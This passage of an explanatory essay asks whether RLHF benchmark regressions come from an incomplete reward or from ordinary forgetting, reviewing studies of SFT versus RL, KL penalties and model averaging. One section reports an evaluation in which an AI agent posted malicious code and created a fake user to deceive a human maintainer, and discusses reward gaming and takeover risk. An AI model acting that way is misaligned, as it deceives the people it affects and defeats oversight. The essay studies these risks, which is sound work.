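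Distance in the weights themselves is more promising. Training takes a limited number of small steps, and the step that raises the reward fastest may also happen to lower translation. Avoiding the damage means taking a slightly different step, which gains slightly less reward. The cost depends on the angle θ between the direction in weight space that raises the reward fastest and the one that raises translation fastest. For a small step of fixed length, the best step that leaves translation alone keeps this share of the possible gain:

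$$\frac{\text{gain when translation is spared}}{\text{largest possible gain}} = \sin\theta = \sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta}$$

If the cosine is −0.1, sparing translation costs only half a percent of the reward gain. If it is −0.5, the cost is about 13 percent. (These cosines are illustrations, not measurements.)

In the first case the two explanations are nearly the same. Losing translation ability raises reward, but by so little that a developer could prevent the loss while giving up almost no reward, and it would be odd to treat it as a warning about powerful optimizers. In the second case the trade-off is substantial, and the proxy explanation is much stronger. The theorem covers both cases because it requires only that each sacrifice bring some gain, however small.

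Response length, the remaining candidate, can be scarce. In a 200-word answer, caveats take space from detail. But a customer's story and a French translation never have to fit into the same response, so they don't compete for length. Length better explains trade-offs between qualities of a single answer, including cases where the reward directly favors the loss of a quality.

Length may also affect the reading tests indirectly. If labelers like full sentences and the model learns to write them everywhere, then the reward encouraged the habit that lowered its F1 scores, as the proxy explanation requires. In that case, though, the model lost a terse style and may still understand the paragraph as well as before.

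The InstructGPT results don't establish that any of these resources was scarce enough to force the losses. They are evidence against scarce capacity on one test at one model size, and they don't show how much updates to shared weights interfere with each other. Theorem 1 therefore can't settle the cause of the regressions, because it assumes a shared budget and the two explanations disagree about whether that budget exists.

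### Newer results on small errors in the objective

Since 2025, several papers have examined how wrong an objective has to be before optimizing it does serious harm. Their results are mostly alarming, but the errors they study often differ from leaving an ability out of the objective.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) suppose in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that developers can guarantee that an agent's values agree with human values almost everywhere. They then ask whether the agent's values could still be catastrophic, meaning that as optimization grows stronger, the outcome approaches the worst possible one by human standards.

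Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches and so four possible settings. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. An agent could share the first three ratings exactly but give the crash a 1, so optimizing its values would cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that a test allowing even one wrong rating can let a catastrophic agent through in any finite world where, by human standards, some states are better than others and none is perfect. A similar result holds in a continuous world, where the agent's values can match human values everywhere except for a thin spike at the worst state.

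These proofs show that such values exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call the spiked example not particularly natural. The example also involves a proxy that stops tracking its target. The agent's values leave nothing out, but they are wrong about one state.

Another of their results bears more directly on omission. It concerns an agent whose values include every attribute that people care about, and rise with each of them, but weigh them differently than people do. Cross and colleagues consider all the states in which no attribute can increase without another falling. If people would consider any of those states terrible, some proxy of this kind leads to it. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely.

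In the four-attribute website example, a proxy that includes all four attributes but gives the first one 100 times the weight of each of the others ends with a utility of about 10.3, lower than the 14.1 reached by the proxy that left out two attributes. So adding translation to a reward wouldn't guarantee much by itself, because a tiny weight on it could be nearly as bad as none.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study the error of rewarding a step toward a goal as if it were the goal itself. Their example has three states: a common state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1, and a goal state with a large reward. The agent must pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal, and then spends a long time back in the common state.

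If the goal is worth 100 and a round trip takes 1,000 steps, pursuing it earns about 0.1 per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, an agent can collect 5 per step by staying there forever, while its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. This mistake is easy to make when learning from human choices, since people often choose something for what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues expect severe harm where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the states that are useful only for reaching them are easy to stay in. The reward in this case is also distorted rather than incomplete.

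The same three researchers make a broader argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They consider agents that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes, including objectives learned through RLHF, and give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe. To prevent this through the objective alone, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. For a sense of scale, a ranking of nine responses carries at most about 18.5 bits, so InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 rankings could carry at most about 76 kilobytes. (The reward model also draws on what its network learned from human text.)

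Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note that most known cases of agents exploiting a flawed reward are benign. Under their conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, and the danger comes from extraordinary competence. They also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. A benchmark regression, such as a lower reading score, is close to the reverse of this danger because the model has become less competent at something. It is therefore not an early case of the danger they describe, though their argument may still be right.

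### The worry in 2026

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, is now among the most prominent people warning about what such training could lead to. In November 2026, he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto at Geoffrey Hinton's invitation. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano told the audience that there is a high risk of AI systems taking control from humans within three years, and put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

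Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Hinton described RLHF as a temporary band-aid, because it gives models an incentive to get high scores and doesn't teach them to help people. Christiano's example was a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software site, then created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable.

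This is a worry about proxies, and a much more serious one than lost BLEU points. But the failure he describes is gaming the grade, in which a high score stops being a sign of good work. It doesn't require the reward to have left out an ability, and the agent in his example showed considerable skill. The remedies differ too. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the following week, the host summarizes Christiano's view that fixing exploitable rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

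## The case that the losses are ordinary forgetting

The proxy explanation requires that reward and translation compete for a scarce resource. Forgetting can happen without that competition, as long as the model uses the same weights for stories and translation. An update calculated only from customers' stories can then damage translation by accident, even when another update would have improved the stories just as much and left translation intact.

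### How an update can do damage for nothing

At each step, the training code uses only the current examples to calculate a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights reduces the error (or raises the reward) fastest. If none of those examples involves the old task, the gradient contains no information about which changes would harm that task.

An invented network with two weights, u and v, shows what can happen. It answers u on the old task, where the right answer is 1, and u + v on the new task, where the right answer is 3. Both weights start at 1, so the old answer is right and the new one is too low by 1. Training reduces the new task's error, ½(u + v − 3)². Raising u reduces this error as much as raising v does, so every step raises both equally. The table uses a step size of 0.25.

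| Stage | u | v | New answer (should be 3) | Old answer (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After one step | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| After two steps | 1.375 | 1.375 | 2.75 | 1.375 |
| End of training | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| End of training on both tasks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Training on the new task alone ends with a perfect new answer and an old answer that is off by half. But u = 1 and v = 2 would have been perfect on both tasks, so the damage to the old answer was unnecessary. Adding the old task's error, ½(u − 1)², to the training loss leads to that solution. Replay can restore an ability in the same way, without reducing the reward.

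Sparing the old task slows learning here but doesn't change the final score. By the sine formula given earlier, the best small first step that leaves u alone achieves only 71 percent of the largest possible gain. So the gradients for two tasks can conflict even when the abilities are compatible. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found a similar slowdown in real models, where low learning rates can reduce forgetting but need many more steps.

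A network with a single weight couldn't answer both questions correctly, because the weight would have to be both 1 and 3. Training on both tasks would only produce a compromise of 2. The proxy explanation holds only if real networks resemble this case, at least for the abilities that declined.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves a related result for a simple linear classifier. Its training demonstrations are all correct, but they also follow a style particular to the task. Fitting that style can shift the boundary between answers and make the classifier wrong where it used to be right. Preference training teaches a lot of style, so it could have a similar effect, though the proof covers only a model that outputs a single token.

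### Fine-tuning with and without a reward

If updating the weights is enough to cause the losses, they should also appear when training has no reward to maximize. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared training with and without a reward. They taught Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. Some models learned by SFT, for example by imitating mathematics solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, that reached the right answer. Others trained on the same prompts by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty.

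How much a model forgets depends on its training settings, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method and compared each method's best results. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and coding. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with SFT had forgotten far more. The reinforcement learning models' scores on the six benchmarks barely changed, while in mathematics even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses.

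Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. This took hundreds of runs, so they used a small image classifier. They first trained it to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognize items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone while tracking how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so a network could score perfectly in many different ways.

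The KL divergence between the original and the retrained network, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting best. A curve fitted to it accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved had R² values of only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the KL divergence had an R² of 0.71.

An "oracle" version of SFT tested whether the divergence mattered more than the training method. For each image, its labels came from the fully correct distribution closest to the original network's. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. Always answering "0" would be fully correct, but its KL divergence from the original is 1.83. Giving each even digit 0.2 is also fully correct, and its divergence is only 0.22. Networks trained on the oracle labels forgot even less than those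 trained with reinforcement learning.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to where the training responses come from. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own responses and strengthens the successful ones, so it tends to find a solution near the starting point. SFT pulls the model toward whatever produced the demonstrations, which may be far from that point. They prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards and under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest policy that always succeeds. They say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old abilities. Limited capacity and interference between shared weights are two possibilities.

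### A second comparison, with a weaker link to KL

*Retaining by Doing* reports the same contrast in larger models. Its SFT models were trained on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and its reinforcement learning again rewarded correct answers. The table shows changes in percentage points. "Loss" is the average drop in score on tasks outside the training, so a negative loss is an improvement.

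| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
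| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

KL divergence was a much weaker predictor of forgetting in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit). Reinforcement learning produced small divergences and small losses, but among the supervised models a larger divergence did not always come with a larger loss. After training on general knowledge, a 1-billion-weight Llama model that imitated its own correct answers had a divergence of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points. The version that imitated the larger model's answers had a larger divergence, 48.4, but lost only 28.9 points.

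The first of those models fits poorly with Shenfeld and colleagues' account. They prove that keeping only the original model's correct answers amounts to sampling from the closest fully correct policy. The model was therefore trained in roughly the same way as their oracle, yet it ended up far from its starting point and forgot badly. One likely reason is that training overshot. The small models in *Retaining by Doing* used a learning rate 20 times that of the large ones, and repeated passes over a fixed set of answers can push a model well beyond matching them. Collecting fresh answers from the current model at the start of each pass removed most of the forgetting.

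### The learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning came from the settings used. They repeated the worst case in the table, in which Llama 3.1 8B lost 38.5 points after SFT on general knowledge. With different settings, SFT matched the gain from reinforcement learning and caused essentially no loss. When they taught Qwen 2.5 7B to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 points but prevented a loss of 9.27 points on the old ones.

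*Retaining by Doing* had also tried a lower learning rate and found that SFT then failed to reach the same performance, even with more passes over the data. Joshi and colleagues' smaller batches may explain the different result, because they allow more updates per pass. But their approach didn't always work. When trained on US bar exam questions, the best SFT model gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 elsewhere, while a method that trains on the model's own outputs gained 26.7 and lost 5.4.

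These results weaken the claim that SFT inherently forgets more than reinforcement learning, but they strengthen the forgetting explanation itself. If two runs learn the new task about equally well and only one damages old abilities, learning the task didn't require the damage. As a defender of the proxy explanation could point out, SFT's objective of matching the demonstrations is also incomplete. But both runs had that objective, so its incompleteness can't explain the difference between them.

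An experiment on the order of training data supports the same conclusion. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, saved the successful responses from reinforcement learning runs and used them for SFT, once in their original order and once shuffled. Neither SFT version had a reward to maximize. In all six settings, the models trained in the original order lost more of what they had learned during training. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learning to code, the average fall from each problem's best success rate was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling. The models trained in the original order also reached higher peaks, so they had more to lose, but the difference in peaks was only 4.3 points. The experiment measured losses on the kind of problem the model was training on, not on unrelated abilities.

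Two other 2026 papers complicate the link between KL divergence and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between the two on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six models per comparison. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities than an SFT model, despite a larger divergence. Their study is not a direct replication because they used one 3-billion-parameter model, applied reinforcement learning after SFT, and measured divergence on the old tasks.

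How much a model forgets also depends on where its demonstrations come from. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used one Qwen model's solutions to teach both another Qwen model and Google's Gemma. Gemma forgot much more broadly than the Qwen student, which beat the reinforcement learning models on a difficult science test outside its training.

### From correctness rewards to human preferences

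The comparisons show that large losses don't require reward maximization, so the size of an 18-point drop on a reading test is not itself a sign that optimizing for reward caused it. The comparisons also show that forgetting can cause such losses, but not that it caused InstructGPT's.

The finding that reinforcement learning caused so little forgetting in these experiments makes InstructGPT's losses harder to explain, because the largest ones appeared during reinforcement learning. One obvious difference is that Shenfeld and colleagues and *Retaining by Doing* rewarded correct answers, whereas InstructGPT maximized a learned estimate of human preference. If this difference caused the losses, it would support the proxy explanation.

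The difference in rewards could also matter even if there is no trade-off between reward and old abilities. A correctness reward has a maximum, and in GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, a prompt stops affecting the weights once every answer is correct. With a reward model, training keeps changing the weights because the model can nearly always score one answer slightly above another.

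The best policy can also be much farther from the starting model. If a model already answers correctly half the time, the closest always-correct policy has a KL divergence of 0.69 from it. But a reward model may give its highest score to a one-in-a-million response, which had a divergence of 13.8 in the earlier example. Training toward such a response would push the policy harder away from the starting model, and the resulting damage to translation could still be accidental.

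Correctness rewards can also cause substantial losses under harder conditions. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five tasks in succession. After all five, a 4-billion-parameter model's average on 11 outside benchmarks had fallen from 59.5 to between 50.9 and 53.1, depending on the reinforcement learning algorithm. With SFT, it fell to 44.9. So forgetting could still explain InstructGPT's losses under reinforcement learning, even though the experiments most favorable to reinforcement learning would not have predicted them.

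A closer comparison would train one model on a learned preference reward and another on a correctness reward, using the same prompts and moving both models the same distance from the starting point. *RL's Razor* includes a partial version of this comparison using SimPO, an algorithm that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. On the chemistry task, SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. But its pairs were correct and incorrect answers written by other models, not human choices.

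### Why a much stronger KL penalty failed

In the InstructGPT experiments, a KL penalty 100 times the default still didn't fully restore the reading scores. If KL divergence predicts forgetting, penalizing it should reduce forgetting, but the prediction and the penalty differ in several ways that could explain this result.

The RLHF penalty uses D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the trained model's responses, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' best predictor of forgetting used D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the original model's responses and so increases more when behavior is lost. For example, if responses that made up half of the original model's probability fall to a combined share of one in a thousand, D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 0.69 and D_KL(π_ref ‖ π) is 2.76.

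*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) also notes that the theory behind RL's Razor uses one direction of the KL divergence, while researchers usually measure forgetting against the other. This mismatch is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the direction that RLHF uses still predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.93 in the image experiments.

The choice of prompts probably matters more. Luo and colleagues prove that staying close to the old model on the old task's prompts limits how much performance there can fall:

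$$|\text{change in old-task score}| \;\le\; B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and D̄ is the average divergence per token from the old model to the new one, measured on the old task. With scores from 0 to 1, a maximum of 100 tokens and an average divergence of 0.0002, the score can change by at most 0.1. A penalty on new-task prompts does not guarantee this limit unless the two tasks are similar. InstructGPT's penalty covered customers' prompts and left translation almost unconstrained.

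This seems to conflict with *RL's Razor*, which also measured divergence on the new task. The two findings are compatible if that divergence reflects how much training has changed the weights overall. Across ordinary runs, larger weight changes affect behavior on all kinds of prompts, so divergence on the new task predicts damage elsewhere. A penalty limits divergence on the prompts where it is measured, but the weights can still change in ways that affect only other prompts, which would be a small case of Goodhart's law in its original sense.

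The starting point explains little, since Ouyang and colleagues got similar results with a different reference model. Training instability could still be an explanation. The training code estimates the penalty from sampled responses, so multiplying the penalty by 100 also multiplies the noise in that estimate, which can change the weights without improving anything. Labelers rated the model with the strongest penalty poorly, which is consistent with instability, but they might have done the same if the model had learned little from the reward.

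Later experiments also found little benefit from the usual penalty. *Retaining by Doing* found that removing it made no consistent difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Luo and colleagues found that the penalty reduced learning on new tasks without reliably improving retention across three model sizes.

### Model size

In 2022 it looked as if larger models might avoid these losses. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had reported that modest alignment methods did not compromise the performance of large models. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) then found that RLHF severely lowered small models' benchmark scores but improved the zero-shot scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, without changing their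 few-shot scores.

InstructGPT showed the opposite pattern, with the largest model losing the most on reading and translation. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic averaged seven benchmarks, of which five were multiple-choice and none tested translation. Joshi and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores held up fairly well after fine-tuning, while most of the losses came on tests where the model had to write an answer. Those losses may partly occur because the model still has the knowledge but doesn't answer in the right form, which a better prompt could fix.

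More recent work doesn't support a simple rule about size. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their chemistry experiment with SFT on Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The larger models started with better general abilities but lost just as much of them for the same gain on the new task. Joshi and colleagues found severe forgetting at 14 billion weights with poor settings, and little or none with better ones. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), however, found that larger models kept more of their helpfulness and safety after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

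The task can matter more than the number of weights. *CFA* (2026) reports reinforcement learning experiments on Qwen models that handle images and text. After learning a navigation task, the 4-billion-weight model lost at most 2.2 points on any outside benchmark. The 2-billion model lost 40.5 points on one test, and the 8-billion model lost 15.0 to 22.6 on two. When trained on puzzles or medical questions instead, the 4-billion model lost 25.0 to 38.9 points on its worst benchmark.

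Even if larger models clearly regressed less, that would not settle what caused the InstructGPT losses. Extra capacity would ease a real trade-off, but it may also reduce accidental damage by giving the network more ways to learn a task without disturbing other skills.

### The argument for a negative alignment tax

Anthropic's results encouraged a stronger claim, that alignment training can make models more capable overall. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum essay, uses RLHF as its main example. It argues that GPT-4 is both far more useful and better aligned than its base model, and that AI companies adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete. If alignment generally made models more useful in this way, developers would have less reason to skip it.

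One commenter on the essay objected that RLHF improves usefulness because people reward helpful answers, while training for harmlessness probably still reduces it, since users complain about refusals. On this view, an aligned assistant should be compared with one trained only to be helpful, not with a raw model. Another commenter pointed out that a method can make AI more useful on average while safe advanced AI remains harder to build than dangerous advanced AI.

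The essay's evidence does little to settle the dispute over regressions. The reward measures something close to usefulness to customers, so usefulness should rise under either explanation. The zero-shot gains in Anthropic's larger models are more informative because they came on benchmarks the reward did not target. They are evidence against the idea that optimizing an incomplete reward must lower whatever the reward omits, but not against the narrower claim that it lowers abilities that compete with the reward.

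## How far averaging, penalties and data selection remove the losses

If the losses from RLHF are accidental damage, developers should be able to remove them while keeping nearly all of the reward. But if abilities and reward compete for something scarce, every remedy should reduce the reward, however well developers tune it. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Yong Lin, Hangyu Lin and colleagues tested nine existing remedies on the same small model.

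### Ten rounds of training on the best responses

The model was OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's Llama with 3 billion weights. Its pretraining text is public, so the team could also test replay. They first fine-tuned the model on users' conversations with ChatGPT, then trained it on Anthropic's human comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Most of the experiments used a simpler method than PPO. In each round, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and the team kept the response to each prompt that the reward model scored highest, which is called best-of-n sampling. The team then fine-tuned the model on these 2,048 responses and used the fine-tuned model in the next round.

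Over ten rounds, the reward rose while scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on a group of multiple-choice tests that the paper calls "common sense" rose at first and then fell.

Both explanations are consistent with that rise and fall. There may have been unused budget at the start, as in the website example that began at (1, 1, 5, 5), which would fit the proxy explanation. If forgetting is the cause, early updates may have helped the model use its existing knowledge, and later ones then disturbed that knowledge.

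### How to read a reward-forgetting curve

Training less also reduces the losses, so the test of a remedy is how much ability it keeps at a given reward. Researchers plot reward on the horizontal axis and benchmark score on the vertical axis. The starting model is at the upper left and the fully trained model is at the lower right. Changing a remedy's strength traces a curve between them, and a higher curve is better.

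In an invented example, full training raises the reward from 0 to 4 and lowers a reading score from 40 to 30. A remedy that gives a reward of 2 and a reading score of 36 recovers 60 percent of the loss. But if stopping training early gives the same reward and a score of 37, the remedy is worse than stopping early. The strongest version of the forgetting explanation implies that some method can reach a reward of 4 while keeping the reading score at 40.

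### Averaging the model before and after

The remedy that did best needs no further training. Model averaging takes the weights before RLHF, θ₀, and the weights after it, θ, and mixes them:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

An α of 0 gives the starting model, and an α of 1 gives the fully trained one. If a weight was 2.0 before RLHF and 3.0 after, an α of 0.2 sets it to 2.2. Since the mixing happens after training, a developer can try many values of α without retraining the model.

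Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, two penalties on how far the weights move, and a moving average of the weights during training. They also tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the update to a much smaller set of adjustable numbers, and distillation, which penalizes differences between the new model's outputs and the old one's. All of these methods reduced both the losses and the reward, but averaging gave a better trade-off between the two than nearly all the others.

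The comparison may have favored averaging. The team tested the penalties, LoRA and distillation by training a fresh copy of the starting model on the best responses from a completed run. The earlier comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning suggest that training on another model's responses can itself increase forgetting.

The paper recommends an α of 0.2. Its formula and implementation notes both put the starting model at α = 0, so the recommended mix is 20 percent RLHF model and 80 percent pre-RLHF model. The paper reports that even this surprisingly small RLHF share reduced the losses without hurting alignment performance. Its main comparison was less favorable, because averaging also lowered reward somewhat.

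To test KL penalties, the team switched to PPO and tried coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty prevented some of the loss in ability, but averaging preserved much more ability at the same reward. Coefficients below 0.05 were unusable. Across more than 20 runs, they made training collapse before it reached its highest reward, with the model suddenly refusing to answer or leaving sentences unfinished.

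Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on translation and the common-sense tests. At its strongest, it mixed in four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. Lin and colleagues suggest that this was still too little to cover everything the model had learned. With 400 million tokens (words or word fragments) of alignment data, the replayed text would come to 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.13 percent of the 1.2 trillion used in pretraining. (The paper gives 0.03 percent, which matches 400 million tokens.)

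The InstructGPT team had also replayed a small sample, and recovered about three quarters of the translation performance its largest model had lost. So low coverage doesn't always prevent recovery, though the two experiments differ in model size and training method.

### Averaging some layers more than others

Lin and colleagues explain the success of averaging with a simplified classifier. Two models each rely on n features, n_o of which they share, and each feature fails with probability p. If the models' tasks have the same possible answers, accuracy changes as follows:

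$$F_p\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big)\;\longrightarrow\;F_p\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right)$$

The left side is the accuracy of either model alone, the right side is the accuracy of their average, and F_p is an increasing function. If the models share no features, averaging multiplies the quantity inside F_p by about 1.41, because many different features are unlikely to fail together. Averaging changes nothing if the models share every feature, and it brings no improvement if the two tasks have no answers in common.

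The team expected averaging to help most in a language model's first layers, because many tasks use the way those layers represent words. They divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three parts and averaged one part at a time, leaving the other two as they were after RLHF. Averaging the first eight layers improved both the benchmark scores and the reward.

This is better evidence for the forgetting explanation than the overall curve is. If partly undoing the changes to those layers raises the reward, the abilities lost through those changes were not lost in exchange for higher reward.

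The team then gave each part its own value of α. They used an automatic search to find the three values that best reproduced high-reward responses from the RLHF model, keeping the average α fixed. This improved on ordinary averaging. Dividing the model into six or nine parts instead of three raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension. The team attributes this to overfitting, but the proxy explanation also predicts it, since more parts give the search for reward more freedom.

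The team also applied the method to two models that other developers had trained with DPO. The win rate is the percentage of AlpacaEval 2.0 instructions for which GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answer to a reference model's.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| After layer-wise averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
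| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| After layer-wise averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose slightly. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so the larger gain in win rate amounts to about ten of them. The comparison also omits the models' scores before DPO, so we can't tell how much of the loss averaging recovered. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not fully eliminate the alignment tax, and they leave open whether some minimum tax is unavoidable.

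### Losses question by question

The survey of almost 30 cases by Harmon and colleagues is less encouraging about averaging, although it finds smaller losses to begin with. From the questions that went from right to wrong, they subtracted the number expected from guessing. On a test with k options, that number is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-a_{\text{after}}\big)$$

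where a is the share of questions answered correctly. The first factor estimates how many of the earlier right answers were lucky guesses, and the second is the chance that the later model gets such a question wrong.

Suppose a model's score on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 percent, with 14 percent of questions going from right to wrong and 4 percent from wrong to right. Chance accounts for 2 points of each change. Subtracting that leaves a loss of 12 percent and a gain of 2 percent, although the average fell by only 10 points.

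The table gives corrected losses and gains as percentages of all questions, averaged over categories.

| Model and training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, raw model to assistant | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, raw model to assistant | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw model to assistant | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, raw model to reasoning model (QwQ) | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| QwQ, further reinforcement learning (INTELLECT-2) | 1.3 | 1.4 |
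| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics training (OpenMath2) | 28.8 | 4.2 |

In the first three rows, the models gained more than they lost, so an average would show no regression. These rows compare raw models with the finished assistants, so they include the effects of supervised fine-tuning and don't isolate the effect of preference training.

The losses were largest in "culture" and "knowledge," where Llama 3.1 lost 25.3 percent and 20.6 percent, but it gained 19.3 percent in mathematics. These labels are broader than the tests. "Culture" consists of one test about sports and one about recommending films, and "knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories.

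Some of the largest losses came from narrowly trained models and were partly due to the format of their answers. Harmon and colleagues found that some coding models gave a number when the question asked for an option's letter, or put the answer inside Python code. Such a model has still become less useful to anyone who asks for a letter.

### Why averaging failed in the larger survey

Harmon and colleagues also tried to repair models by averaging ("merging") them, and concluded that this doesn't reliably reduce forgetting. Their α is the share of the earlier model, the reverse of the convention above, so their 0.2 mixes in only 20% of the earlier model, compared with 80% for the 0.2 that *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* recommends.

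They tested three pairs of models. One combined Qwen2.5 with a version further pretrained on code. That label may be wrong, because almost all the scores listed for the pair match those of the coding model before and after it was trained as an assistant. The other two pairs combined the Qwen2.5 assistant with OpenThinker and OpenThinker3, versions trained on long written-out reasoning. None of the pairs consisted of a model immediately before and after RLHF.

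The OpenThinker3 merger did far more harm than good. With only 20 percent of the earlier model mixed in, 33.1 percent of all questions went from right to wrong compared with OpenThinker3, and only 1.8 percent went from wrong to right. The merged model often repeated words or phrases without ever giving an answer. The coding merger also did more harm than good overall.

Averaging worked better with the first OpenThinker. When the mixture contained 80 percent of the earlier model, 12.1 percent of all questions went from wrong to right compared with OpenThinker, and 6.6 percent went from right to wrong. On mathematics, where reasoning matters, the mixture did slightly worse than OpenThinker, gaining 7.9 percent of the questions and losing 9.4 percent.

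Harmon and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. One is that they merged only two models at a time, while other researchers often merge eight or more. But *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* also merged two, so this can't explain why the results disagree. Their other suggestion, that the weights had moved too far apart, is more plausible. Averaging works only if the models along the straight line between two sets of weights also work well. Ten rounds of fine-tuning on 2,048 responses may keep the weights close enough for averaging to work, while long training on reasoning may not.

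The two papers also evaluate merged models by different standards. Lin and colleagues test whether averaging keeps more ability than other remedies at the same reward, so it can succeed even if a large loss remains. Harmon and colleagues test whether the merged model answers the questions that the separate models could answer, and they count each lost answer even if the merged model gains a different one. The results from Harmon and colleagues show that averaging is not a general remedy for forgetting, but they don't contradict its success after a short RLHF run.

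### Merging at every step

Averaging had a larger downside in a direct test on preference-trained models. In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained three models with DPO on about 61,000 pairs of responses, then averaged each with the model it started from. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 scores.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | After averaging |
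|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 3.99 | 4.79 | 3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 10.71 | 11.66 | 10.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.92 | 24.10 | 24.12 |

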